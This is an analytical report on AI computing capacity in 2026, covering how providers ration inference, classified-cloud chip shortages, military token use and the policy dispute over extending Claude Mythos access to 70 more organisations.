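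The cause was a feedback loop through the cache. Slower answers kept sessions open longer, so more sessions competed for the same memory. The chips then threw out caches that they soon had to recompute, which slowed answers further. In a similar test, ending all the sessions left over from the burst restored normal service within two minutes. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports the same kind of failure and finds that suspending running work ends the slowdown far more reliably than turning new work away. If that holds for commercial fleets, a right to interrupt other users would help an agency in such a slowdown more than a ban on new customers.

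A commercial fleet has far more than two chips, and doubling the load is a severe test. The same system recovered from a one-third increase within twenty minutes. In two sets of records from the Chinese company Alibaba, the busiest ten minutes were 16 to 49 percent above the hourly average. But in simulations by Lu and colleagues, bursts of 25 to 50 percent were enough to keep a system already close to its limit from recovering. More cache raised the load a system could recover from but did not always remove the danger.

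Customers' retries also add to the load. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a test on one chip in which programs that gave up after eight seconds and tried again raised demand by 35 percent. The same increase would push the 84 percent in the invented example past 100.

A provider can't always add machines quickly enough to prevent these slowdowns. When demand for a model rises, software can assign more chips to it only if some are idle, and it must first start the serving program and load the weights. *PhOSv1* (2026) reports that starting from scratch takes seconds or even minutes, and *OServe* (2026) also measured minutes for reloading a large model. That is fast enough for the morning rise in demand but too slow for a sudden burst.

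### How providers ration capacity

The most common tool is a rate limit, a cap on the requests and tokens each customer may send per minute, which protects other customers from a heavy user. At Anthropic, a customer's allowance refills continuously up to a maximum. A program that exceeds it gets an error message stating how long to wait, according to Anthropic's support pages. The limits don't guarantee any customer a minimum level of service, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes them as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums".

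Rate limits matter for the April dispute because they let a company add customers while limiting the load they add. In the invented example, the company could admit all 70 newcomers and cap each at 0.34 percent of capacity. Utilisation would then stay at or below 84 percent as long as the first 50 customers did not increase their use. Officials worried only about compute could have asked for such a cap instead of opposing the expansion.

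Reserved capacity gives a customer a guarantee that a rate limit does not, but it makes everyone else wait longer. Suppose the company reserves 20 percent of its capacity for the agency, which normally uses half of that. The other customers' work, which needs 74 percent of total capacity, then has to fit into the remaining 80 percent. Those machines are 92.5 percent utilised, and the simple formula gives a wait of more than 12 job lengths, about twice what these customers would face if the agency had priority on shared machines. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict separation is often too costly for this reason. Many providers prefer quotas and weighted queues, which give each customer a set share of the machines at busy times and let others use whatever part of that share is idle.

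Priority tiers are a compromise between the two. Customers with existing commitments to Anthropic's Priority Tier have signed up for a set number of input and output tokens per minute for one to twelve months. Their requests go ahead of all others up to that amount, and any beyond it get standard service. The target is 99.5 percent uptime, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime a month. The French developer Mistral charges 1.75 times its standard price for a similar service, according to its *Priority Tier* page. Such a tier only works if most customers don't buy it, because buyers gain little when most other requests have priority too.

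Anthropic's Priority Tier does not cover Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, so an agency that wants to be served first on those models needs its own arrangement with the company.

Other customers can wait, and providers offer them discounts to do so. Anthropic has offered 50 percent off batch jobs, which don't need an answer at a fixed time. Providers can run these jobs in quiet hours and postpone or interrupt them with little harm when urgent work comes in. The larger their share of the load, the less a provider disrupts other customers by putting an agency first.

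A provider can also send requests to a smaller model, whose weights take up less memory and leave more room for users. This works for summarising a document, but it is less useful to someone who wants Mythos to find flaws that weaker models miss.

### Taking chips from research

The largest pool of compute a developer could draw on is often the compute it uses for its own research. In a 2025 text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes using all its inference machines for customers during the day and moving some to research and training at night, when demand is low.

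Moving machines away from research for a longer period delays the next model. Gan offers a way to estimate the delay. In his baseline, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a developer that halves its research compute still works at about 71 percent of its former pace. In his scenario, half of all compute goes to research that makes models more capable, and 18 months of work remain. Moving one percentage point of compute away from that research delays the end of the work by 0.11 months, or about three days. This result depends on the assumed square-root relationship. If speed were instead proportional to compute, halving the compute would halve the pace.

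On this estimate, a developer could make room for quite a few customers while setting its research back only modestly. Some chips are easier to reassign than others. A large training run uses thousands of them in step, so taking some away usually means stopping the run and restarting it on fewer machines from its last saved state. Small experiments are easier to postpone. An agency that asks a developer to make this trade also has a reason to protect the research, because it will probably want the next model too.

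### How to tell whether 70 more users would slow an agency

The agency first needs to find out whether its requests share machines with other customers' requests and, if so, whether its own run first and can interrupt the others.

An investigator would next want minute-by-minute records of how full those machines are at the busiest times, since a daily average hides the peaks. Utilisation alone is not enough, because in experiments by Lu and colleagues, utilisation and queue length gave little warning before the burst. The investigator would also want to know how much cache the open sessions need and how often the chips have to recompute what they had already stored.

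The load the 70 new organisations add depends on how many tokens they use per hour, how long their contexts are and when they work. In the invented example, 40 percent of capacity is free, so they would overload the machines if they averaged more than 0.57 percent of capacity each, slightly less than half the average for the first 50. With real figures, Anthropic could do the same calculation for Mythos in an afternoon, including any machines it could move from other work.

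The agency could also check its own logs. If comparable jobs take no longer on a weekday afternoon than on a Sunday night, and the provider refuses them no more often, other customers are probably not slowing the agency down. It should compare the slowest few percent of its requests as well as the average, because delays show up first in the slowest requests. Anthropic could then admit the new organisations ten at a time and stop if the agency's slowest requests began to take longer.

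## Why are national-security agencies short of computing capacity?

Secret government work can run only in classified cloud, and by 2026 the agencies had too little classified capacity that could power and cool Nvidia's newest systems. Worldwide demand for chips made it harder to catch up. But intelligence agencies and private companies were mostly short of different machines. This makes it less likely that new users of Claude Mythos would slow the government's work, a concern reported in April.

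### The commercial market in 2026

Anthropic had outages in the spring and metered its service at peak hours, a practice that The Philadelphia Inquirer compares to an energy company's rolling blackouts. Its supply of compute was growing fast at the time. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, Forlini reports, and $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If both figures use the same definition, spending rose by about 70 percent from the first quarter to the second. Higher prices can explain only part of that increase. Even if Epoch AI's estimated 30 percent rise in GPU rental prices had applied to every contract, Anthropic would still have rented about 30 percent more compute than in the first quarter. Officials who assessed its capacity in April did so just before it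 grew much larger.

Anthropic has ordered far more capacity for later years. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian report based on figures compiled by The Information, puts Anthropic's agreements over 11 months at 14.8 gigawatts, compared with OpenAI's entire capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Forlini, contracts worth about $417 billion begin in 2026 or 2027, and others worth $125 billion to $150 billion begin between 2028 and 2031. These totals combine several suppliers, so they do not give separate dates for Amazon, Google and Broadcom. But the officials' reported reasoning was sound on this point, because a contract that begins in 2027 could not ease a shortage in April 2026.

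Anthropic got machines sooner from SpaceX, which already had them running. Between May and October, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029. In July it also agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). Money does not seem to be holding the company back. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Hutcheson uses Anthropic as a case study and argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

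In mid-October, an index of actual rentals from specialised cloud companies put the price of Nvidia's older H100 chip at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sellers may have been giving discounts, but the advertised price came from only 36 listings, and the two figures may cover different companies.

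Rental prices for two newer chips, the B200 and B300, diverged in one week at the end of November. The B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while the more expensive B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). This cut the B300's premium over the B200 from about 27 percent to 14 percent. Because prices can move this much in a week, one week's change is weak evidence of a trend.

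The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", which is the best evidence that the shortage had eased. Rents for machines already running fell, which suggests that the servers weren't unsold just because buyers had no powered buildings to put them in. If that were the reason, rents should have risen. So a company that could use whatever Nvidia machines were on offer probably found capacity more easily in December than in the spring. Turbines and memory may still have been scarce, and any particular developer may still have had no capacity to spare.

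### Why spare commercial machines don't help with secret work

The agencies run their classified AI models mainly on isolated networks operated by Amazon Web Services (AWS). To use a model there, an agency needs a copy of the model's weights on machines inside the network. When those machines are all in use, the agency cannot send the extra work to idle machines outside.

The Department of Defense also has several such networks. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior official, listed them in September when he described plans to spread frontier models more widely. SIPR carries secret information, JWICS carries top-secret information, and each special access programme admits only people cleared for it.

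Dividing machines among separate networks makes jobs wait longer on average. In a hypothetical example, twelve machines are busy 80 percent of the time. If they share one queue, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 0.15 times the length of an average job. If the same machines and work are split evenly among three networks, the average wait is 0.75 times that length, five times as long. If a crisis adds work mostly to one network, its users wait even longer, while machines on the other two may sit idle.

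Small networks also get less out of each chip. By Epoch AI's formula for a 72-chip rack, generating 1,000 tokens for each of 50 users takes about 0.9 seconds, and doing the same for 870 users takes 1.3 seconds. The rack therefore produces about a twelfth as many tokens per second with 50 users as with 870. A commercial provider can fill its batches with requests from all over the world, while a top-secret network serves only the people cleared to use it. An agency may therefore need many more chips per token than Anthropic does.

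### The Grace Blackwell shortfall

In May 2026, officials told the New York Times that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies had not set aside enough money in past years to build data centres with the enormous electricity supply and liquid cooling that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip needs. The superchip combines a general-purpose processor, Grace, with Blackwell AI chips. New models also need more computing power than many experts had expected even a year or two earlier, according to the article.

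Classified work has to run in data centres that are physically separate and meet stricter security rules, so companies cannot quickly upgrade a commercial one for it. Even if Congress had immediately approved the $9 billion that the White House wanted for the agencies' chips, AWS and other providers would have needed considerable time to build the facilities. Anthropic could rent a running data centre in Memphis within weeks, but an agency with the same money could not have put secret work there.

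The servers still unsold late in the year could have shortened the agencies' wait for hardware, but the agencies would still have needed a secure building with enough power and cooling.

New suppliers are entering this market. In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for intelligence work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). AWS had opened a secret cloud for private companies' classified work in June and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). Credits help agencies that are short of money but don't add machines. If defence contractors and agencies use the same approved hardware, the service for companies could also make them compete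 for classified computing capacity.

### Which models the agencies could run

According to the officials, the newest versions of ChatGPT require Grace Blackwell chips, and the shortfall made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use them on classified networks. The officials gave no technical reason for the requirement, but older machines may lack enough fast memory for the models' weights and caches.

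Even with suitable machines, the NSA would have needed a separate agreement with OpenAI, because the company's contract with the Department of Defense did not cover the agency. Intelligence officials hoped that the contract they were negotiating with Anthropic would make an agreement with OpenAI easier to reach.

The NSA could keep using Mythos because the model also runs on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently. Each Mythos job therefore takes up more of the older chips, which the agency's other models also need.

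The shortfall also affected which companies the government depended on. On 1 May the Department of Defense announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, and later that day with Oracle, to put their AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", a remark aimed at Anthropic. But the agreements did not supply the machines to run the models, and the department did not say when the models would be available. Three weeks later, the NSA was still relying on Anthropic because of the chips it had. In September, Mazol still described extending frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as a plan.

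Agencies can also do some work on unclassified networks, where newer machines are easier to find. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. A question can reveal which country, person or piece of software interests an analyst, even if no classified document is attached.

Most of this account comes from unnamed current and former officials. The White House refused to discuss the chip shortfall and called the claims selectively sourced and unverified. But Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said publicly the same month that capacity was a problem at every classification level.

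### Do agencies and companies use the same machines?

For classified work they do not, so 70 more companies could not have directly slowed an analyst who ran Mythos on a classified network.

The evidence on unclassified work is less clear. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the agencies' unclassified networks run on the same internet and commercial data centres that the general public uses. But a data centre can reserve separate machines for different customers. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an Army AI service uses Google's Gemini and the government editions of Microsoft's and Amazon's services, "Azure OpenAI Gov" and "AWS Bedrock Gov". In those government editions, soldiers probably compete for machines mainly with other agencies and authorised contractors, and much less with commercial customers such as banks. The companies could clarify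 this by publishing how they divide their machines among customers.

The agencies most exposed to the 70 newcomers were those that used Mythos through Anthropic's own service. These may have included the NSA's red teams and, later, the civilian departments waiting for access in April. The officials' fear was at least plausible for these users.

Private demand can still affect classified work indirectly. AWS has to decide whether to put its next Grace Blackwell systems in commercial or classified data centres, and both kinds need electricians, cooling equipment and chips from the same factories. While engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI are adapting a model to classified hardware, they can't work for other customers. But the seventy organisations would have added little to the demand of a company signing contracts for 14.8 gigawatts.

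### How much AI the military used in the Iran war

The only public figures on the military's use of AI in wartime come from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Stanley said in May that US forces had used Palantir's Maven Smart System to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Use of the department's networks rose fourfold, and agents processed 894 million tokens a day, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*.

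*AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* (Suhy, 2026), an opinion article by a contractor's chief technology officer, cites a far higher figure. It refers to a Breaking Defense report that the whole department used roughly 20 billion tokens a day during the operation. Both figures can be right if agents accounted for less than a twentieth of all use.

Office use does not easily explain the difference. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for everyday work, handled 57 million prompts between its launch in December and late May, or about 350,000 a day. If GenAI.mil had used the remaining 19 billion tokens a day, each prompt would have needed an average of about 55,000 tokens, the length of a long report. Uploaded documents could make some prompts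 that long, but probably not the average one. Other systems may have used much of the total, or the two figures may count different things.

The ideal comparison for military use would be a current count of commercial tokens from models of similar size, but the companies' totals mix large models with small ones. Epoch AI offers a better comparison, estimating that the latest Nvidia chips could produce 500 million output tokens a second for requests of 128,000 tokens. That figure is the most the chips could have produced at the end of 2025, and they spent much of their time on other work.

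The same estimates give a rough idea of the hardware needed. After Epoch AI's correction for real conditions, a 72-chip rack produces at most about 440,000 tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, and about 11,000 a second for requests of 128,000 tokens.

| Reported use in the Iran war | Tokens per day | Tokens per second | Share of 500 million a second | Racks needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
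| Work by agents (DefenseScoop) | 894 million | 10,300 | 0.002% | about 1 |
| Whole department (Suhy) | 20 billion | 231,000 | 0.05% | about 21 |

On these assumptions, a single full rack could have handled the agents' average load. The true number of racks was certainly higher. The calculation assumes a model the size of Kimi K2.6, and a larger one would need more chips. Demand also peaks during an attack, each network needs its own machines, and a commander needs spares in case some fail. But even 21 racks contain only about 1,500 chips, while Colossus 1 has the computing power of 300,000 H100s. If these figures are roughly right, the military was using a tiny part of the world's AI hardware, and its difficulty was getting the right machines on the right networks.

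The war's reported agents processed about 34 billion tokens in 38 days, which would have cost $4.2 million at the list price for output from Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants, about 50 organisations looking for flaws in software, $100 million in free usage, enough to pay for those tokens more than 23 times over. If the agents and these organisations had shared the same machines, the government would have been a small customer, and serving it first would have delayed the others very little.

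Token counts leave out much that determines how many chips a customer needs, including the size of the model. Output tokens usually take more computing power than input tokens, and the department has not said how many of its tokens were input. The counts also omit how long agents held memory while they waited, how high demand rose in the busiest minute, and how many requests the system refused. Software that finds vehicles in drone video may use a great deal of computing power without producing any text.

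### GenAI.mil and the Army's empty token pool

The department had about 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini models. In June, according to DefenseScoop (2026), Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI every day. "Every day" was probably an exaggeration, since the platform had 1.3 million users in late May and had recorded only 57 million prompts, or about 44 per user.

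Mazol gave more useful numbers in September, saying that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used it nearly every day. A report a day later put the number of users in a single week at more than 2 million (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Weekly users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so one figure is probably older or defines a user differently. Either way, use was still growing. The department had just added ChatGPT and Grok for some 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

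Agents may add more load than new users do. In April an official said that staff had created 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, later announced that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands by the end of the platform's first six months. Many of these agents may rarely run, so their number is a poor guide to the load they add.

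The Army, which also used a separate service called Ask Sage, used up its shared pool of tokens by mid-June, after its chief information officer had offered unlimited use in May. Researchers and engineers at one Army command then received an email asking them to use less. Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens* quotes the email, which said it was unclear whether the Army would renew the pool after 1 October. Suhy adds that staff who used little of their allowance had reportedly received emails encouraging them to use more.

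Suhy takes this as a warning about wartime, comparing the 20 billion tokens a day in the Iran war with 100 million a year, which he gives as the Army's entire allocation. But that cannot have been the supply for the whole Army. At the reported allowance of 200,000 tokens per user per month, 100 million would have lasted 42 people for a year, and the Army could have replaced them for $12,500 even at the price of Mythos output. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026) describes the 100 million as the contents of one annual "enterprise pack", and the Army presumably had many packs.

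The Army used up the tokens it had paid for, and none of the reports mentions a lack of chips. More money would have ended this shortage within days, but not the NSA's shortage of Grace Blackwell systems. Suhy is more convincing in his other criticism, that the limits applied equally to someone tidying a slide deck and to someone whose analysis affected a decision about weapons, because the Army had no way to tell their requests apart.

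### The AI chief's warnings

Stanley has warned about a shortage of compute at least twice. In May he said that the department had handed its troops a Ferrari and that he lay awake worrying about running out of fuel for it. He called compute "a bottleneck" and promised announcements. In September he told a conference, "We don't have the capacity", and said the whole industry had the same problem because companies were putting AI into everything.

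Stanley gave no figures for how many requests had failed or how long users had waited, and an official who wants a larger budget has reason to describe a shortage in strong terms. Others in the military see the problem elsewhere. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, a speaker named Anderson calls AI at the strategic level "almost entirely unconstrained" by storage and compute, but says conditions "down at the foxhole" are entirely different. A unit at the front has to manage with the machines, batteries and radio links it can carry, and it cannot reach a data centre in the United States when the link is down.

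Both descriptions may be accurate, each for different systems. A headquarters on an unclassified network can use large commercial clouds, while an intelligence analyst with a top-secret question may find no machine that can run the newest ChatGPT. Stanley was speaking for the whole department, which has users in both situations.

In September he also proposed reducing demand by choosing models of the right size for each task. Besides saving money, this could free the few Grace Blackwell systems on classified networks for the work that needs them, because a smaller model for a task such as summarising reports may run well on the older chips already there.

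## Should national-security users be served first?

There is a good case for serving urgent national-security work first on shared machines. The case for turning private customers away is much weaker, because a developer can usually protect an agency's work without refusing anyone else. In April 2026 the White House wanted Anthropic to refuse 70 organisations.

### The argument in four steps

No official has published the argument in full, so it has to be reconstructed. The worries that The Decoder reports, about Anthropic's limited compute and the government's own access, supply only part of it. To get from them to a refusal, officials also had to assume that the government's use mattered more and that nothing milder would protect it. The whole argument then has four premises:

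1. Anthropic's capacity is fixed in the short run.
2. More private users would slow or reduce the government's use.
3. The use that the government would lose is worth more than the use that the newcomers would gain.
4. No milder measure would protect the government's use.

A refusal on grounds of compute needs all four. But the fear that hackers would get hold of Mythos could justify a refusal even if Anthropic had chips to spare.

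### Is the capacity really fixed?

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that a developer can run short of compute because it often has to buy capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. Buying too much hurts its profits, while customers leave for a competitor if it buys too little. Anthropic had bought too little that spring. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists deals for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, but nobody could build that much capacity within weeks.

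However, the amount of compute available to paying customers can change even if the total is fixed, since at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to other uses in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's prospectus calls the company "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic sells less inference than customers would buy because it values a unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn.

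As a rough calculation, 70 more organisations would have received $140 million in free usage at the rate set by the $100 million for the first 50 or so Glasswing participants. Even if they had used it all within three months, and the list price only just covered the cost of the computing, that would be 2.5 percent of the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter. On Gan's estimate, diverting 2.5 percent of all compute from research throughout an 18-month development period would delay its end by about eight days. The newcomers could have bought more usage, but the total would have to be many times larger before Anthropic lacked the compute to serve them.

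Officials could reply that Anthropic controls this pool and might not slow its own research for their sake. That is true, but it also weakens the case for turning away 70 organisations, because Anthropic would not have had to give the spare machines to the government and could have used them to train its next model.

### Would the newcomers have crowded the government out?

When machines are nearly full and all customers share one queue, new users slow down small customers as well as large ones. So the government's service could have suffered even if it used very little compute.

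National-security users took a small share of Anthropic's compute, but the exact figure is not public. The Department of Defense's reported use during the Iran war gives a generous upper estimate. If all 20 billion tokens a day had been output from Mythos at list price, they would have cost $2.5 million a day, or about $228 million a quarter. That is 4 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter. It is also about 15 percent of the most Anthropic can have spent on compute for paying customers, if their share of that spending was the same as in the first half of the year. The real share was probably far lower, because the department ran most of this work on other companies' models or on its own networks, and because input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens. However, the department's count may not include the NSA's searches for software flaws.

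The officials' worry also fits poorly with how Anthropic was growing. Futurum Group reports that the number of its business customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April. Some were existing customers whose spending had grown, but together they added far more load than the 70 organisations were likely to. No official is reported to have objected to them. If Anthropic could move machines freely between its models, these customers threatened the government's use of Mythos more than the proposed expansion did. The worry about the 70 organisations makes sense only if Mythos ran on a small, separate group of machines that Anthropic could not easily enlarge.

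Many agencies also had problems before they reached any queue, so other customers were not yet slowing them down. In June, agency technology leaders said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos and use it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

### What the last hour of computing is worth

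In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump promised the armed forces and intelligence agencies "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, made the military case most strongly, arguing that success in war depends on sensing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy, so a shortfall in computing capacity "could be catastrophic" (quoted in Ma). Intelligence agencies also have a case because, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, AI is particularly valuable to them for finding intercepted communications that analysts had overlooked.

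Deptula was defending the construction of data centres. Emil Michael, the Department of Defense's technology chief, recalled his alarm at the thought that the software might go down, or a safeguard might refuse a request, in the middle of a fight. An agency could face either problem even on a machine with no other users. Neither Deptula nor Michael was asking for limits on private customers.

Anthropic and the first Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software by late May. When a software maker fixes a flaw, it protects everyone who runs the program, including the government. Foreign attackers would probably target hospitals, banks and utilities, as Vice President Vance had warned in April. It is therefore inaccurate to classify these organizations' use as private and the NSA's use as national security. A water company does national-security work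 when it fixes a flaw in its control system, while an NSA analyst may use a model for a task as routine as shortening an email.

The choice was about how to use a limited amount of computing, since nobody proposed taking Mythos away from the government altogether. It should therefore depend on the value of the work that this amount would make possible or prevent, which economists call marginal value, rather than on whether intelligence or hospital software is more important overall. An invented example shows how different marginal value can be from total value.

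| Work | Machine hours a day | Value per hour | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: urgent warnings | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Agency: ordinary analysis | 400 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Agency: routine office work | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Water utility: checking its control software | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |

The agency's work is worth about 60 times as much as the utility's. But if the agency gives up 50 hours of office work, it loses 250 units of value and the utility gains 2,000, so the utility should get the hours.

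But the agency's loss is limited to 250 units only if it can choose which work to drop. If a crowded machine delays its jobs at random until 50 hours of them are useless, the loss is 50 times the average value of 122.5, or 6,125 units, and the utility should be turned away. The Army was in this position in June because it could not tell its users' requests apart. Officials whose agencies can't rank their own requests have good reason to fear any competition for machines. Ranking the requests would sacrifice less than turning other users away, since the agency would then keep its most valuable work even in a shortage it had caused itself.

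In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the flaws found had been repaired and that Anthropic would not release the details. Finding a flaw protects no one until someone repairs it, and Anthropic itself says that checking and repairing are now the bottleneck. More scanning by the first partners was therefore probably worth little by late May. The newcomers had not yet looked for flaws in their own systems, so their first scans were worth more, provided they had staff to act on the results. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, the newcomers lost little by waiting, but the government would also have lost little by using another model.

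Urgency also favours running agency jobs first, because a missile warning loses its value within minutes, while a bank can scan its software overnight. But it is not a reason to refuse the bank access, which would delay its scan by weeks rather than hours. Between the reports of White House opposition and the June expansion, defenders lost nearly five weeks of the head start that Project Glasswing was supposed to give them.

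### Refusing customers or paying for machines

Most of the case for refusing newcomers depends on whether a milder measure would have worked. Anthropic could have capped the newcomers' use, or run the government's jobs first, in which case the newcomers would hardly have affected those jobs. The government could also have paid for reserved capacity.

Reserving the 21 or so racks needed for the Iran war's 20 billion tokens a day would cost about $144 million a year at the late-November rental price for Nvidia's B300. Reserving three times as many, to allow for peaks and failures, would cost about $430 million. The rack estimate is based on Kimi K2.6, but Mythos may need more chips per token, and classified machines would cost more. Still, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the administration was already redirecting $800 million to get computing capacity faster, in addition to the $9 billion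 it wanted from Congress.

Anthropic may have had no idle machines in April, in which case reserving some for the government would have made other customers wait longer. But a reservation would have spread the loss over Anthropic's whole business instead of putting it all on 70 organisations, most of which wanted Mythos to defend themselves. It would also have given the government a reason to ask for only as much as it needed. An agency pays nothing for a refusal, so its officials have little reason to check whether they need it.

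A refusal has the advantages of working immediately and being easy to reverse. Cutting off a hospital that already relies on Mythos, halfway through a repair, may do more harm than making it wait a month for access. If officials expected new machines by June, a short pause was a defensible precaution, though admitting the organisations in small groups would have been nearly as safe.

The Department of Defense had also made a purchase harder for itself by blacklisting Anthropic. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered a plan, due within 90 days, to give every national-security agency "adequate access to advanced computing resources", including new high-security data centres. He also told agencies to bring in models from several vendors. By then the administration's remedies for a shortage were buying and building, and the published text of the memorandum sets no limit on private customers.

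### Who should give up compute: Gan's model

If an agency needs more of a developer's compute, the developer can take it from private customers or from its own research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is about a similar choice. In Gan's model, a developer divides its compute into a share $x$ for capability research, which makes models more powerful, a share $s$ for safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm, and a share $i$ for customers:

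$$x + s + i = 1.$$

He starts with compute split 50, 5 and 45 percent and assumes that the total doubles every six months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and ends with a model that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator wants more safety research, to lower the risk that people lose control of AI, and has to decide who gives up the compute for it. The regulator may not reduce service to customers by more than a set amount or delay any advance by more than 12 months.

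If the compute comes from customers, they lose service immediately. If it comes from capability research, they wait longer for better models and for the end of development, when the chips used for capability research become free. Gan's main result is that the better choice depends on how much of this freed compute customers could use. If they would end up with more than 63.5 percent of all compute, delay does a lot of harm and customers should give up compute now. Otherwise, capability research should give some up too.

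The answer depends on how much of its compute a developer spends on capability research. Above about 64 percent, each further percentage point adds so little speed that extra safety compute should come from research in any case. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability work and not from "customers who are already rationed". He cautions that the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

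These numbers depend on strong assumptions. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. He models one developer and represents its competitors only by the 12-month limit. He also assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of compute. If it grew in proportion to compute, the threshold would fall from 63.5 to 36.5 percent. If it grew with the fourth root, the threshold would rise to 240 percent, which no customer share can reach. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how quickly customers' needs are satisfied as they get more compute, which is hard to know for hospitals and spy agencies.

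Gan does not include government users, and applying his results to them goes beyond his paper. But his figures allow a first estimate. Let $c_R$ be the service customers eventually lose when research gives up one unit of compute, and $c_C$ the service they lose when they give it up themselves. In his baseline, a unit moved from research to safety removes 1.25 times as much risk as a unit moved from customers. For each unit of lost service, moving compute from customers removes 0.084 units of risk. Moving it from research removes 0.062 if customers can use all the freed chips, and 0.111 if they can use none. Therefore

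$$\frac{c_R}{c_C} = 1.25\cdot\frac{0.084}{0.062} \approx 1.7 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.25\cdot\frac{0.084}{0.111} \approx 0.95.$$

If customers can use all the freed chips, they lose 1.7 times as much when the agency's compute comes from research as when it comes directly from them. If they can use none of the chips, they lose about the same either way. These figures assume a developer with half its compute in research and a change that lasts the whole 18 months. At Anthropic, taking compute from research compares better for customers, because a cut to its larger research effort causes less delay and because its customers hold less compute. If the value of compute to customers grows with its square root, customers who hold 27 percent of compute lose 1.3 times as much from giving up a unit as customers who hold 45 percent.

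Slower capability research also gives safety researchers more time, which Gan counts as a benefit. In his baseline, the extra time alone removes a quarter as much risk as moving the same compute from customers into safety research. Someone who thinks the main danger is falling behind China would count the delay as a harm.

### Depending on companies

Some critics see the dispute over 70 customers as a symptom of the government's dependence on private suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that the agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own and are large customers of a technology they "cannot replicate". He sees the June memorandum as an attempt to gain leverage by offering contracts, bringing in competing suppliers and forbidding any supplier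 to disable a system in use. None of these measures gives an agency more chips during a shortage, although an agency with a second supplier could turn to it for compute.

Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the government should rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain AI systems and accept the extra cost. They point out that government planners decided how industry used scarce materials during the Second World War, while today's military rents its AI. Even the Maven targeting platform belongs to Palantir, though taxpayers paid for its development. They would still let the government buy commercial technology, and they are more concerned about control of data than about chips.

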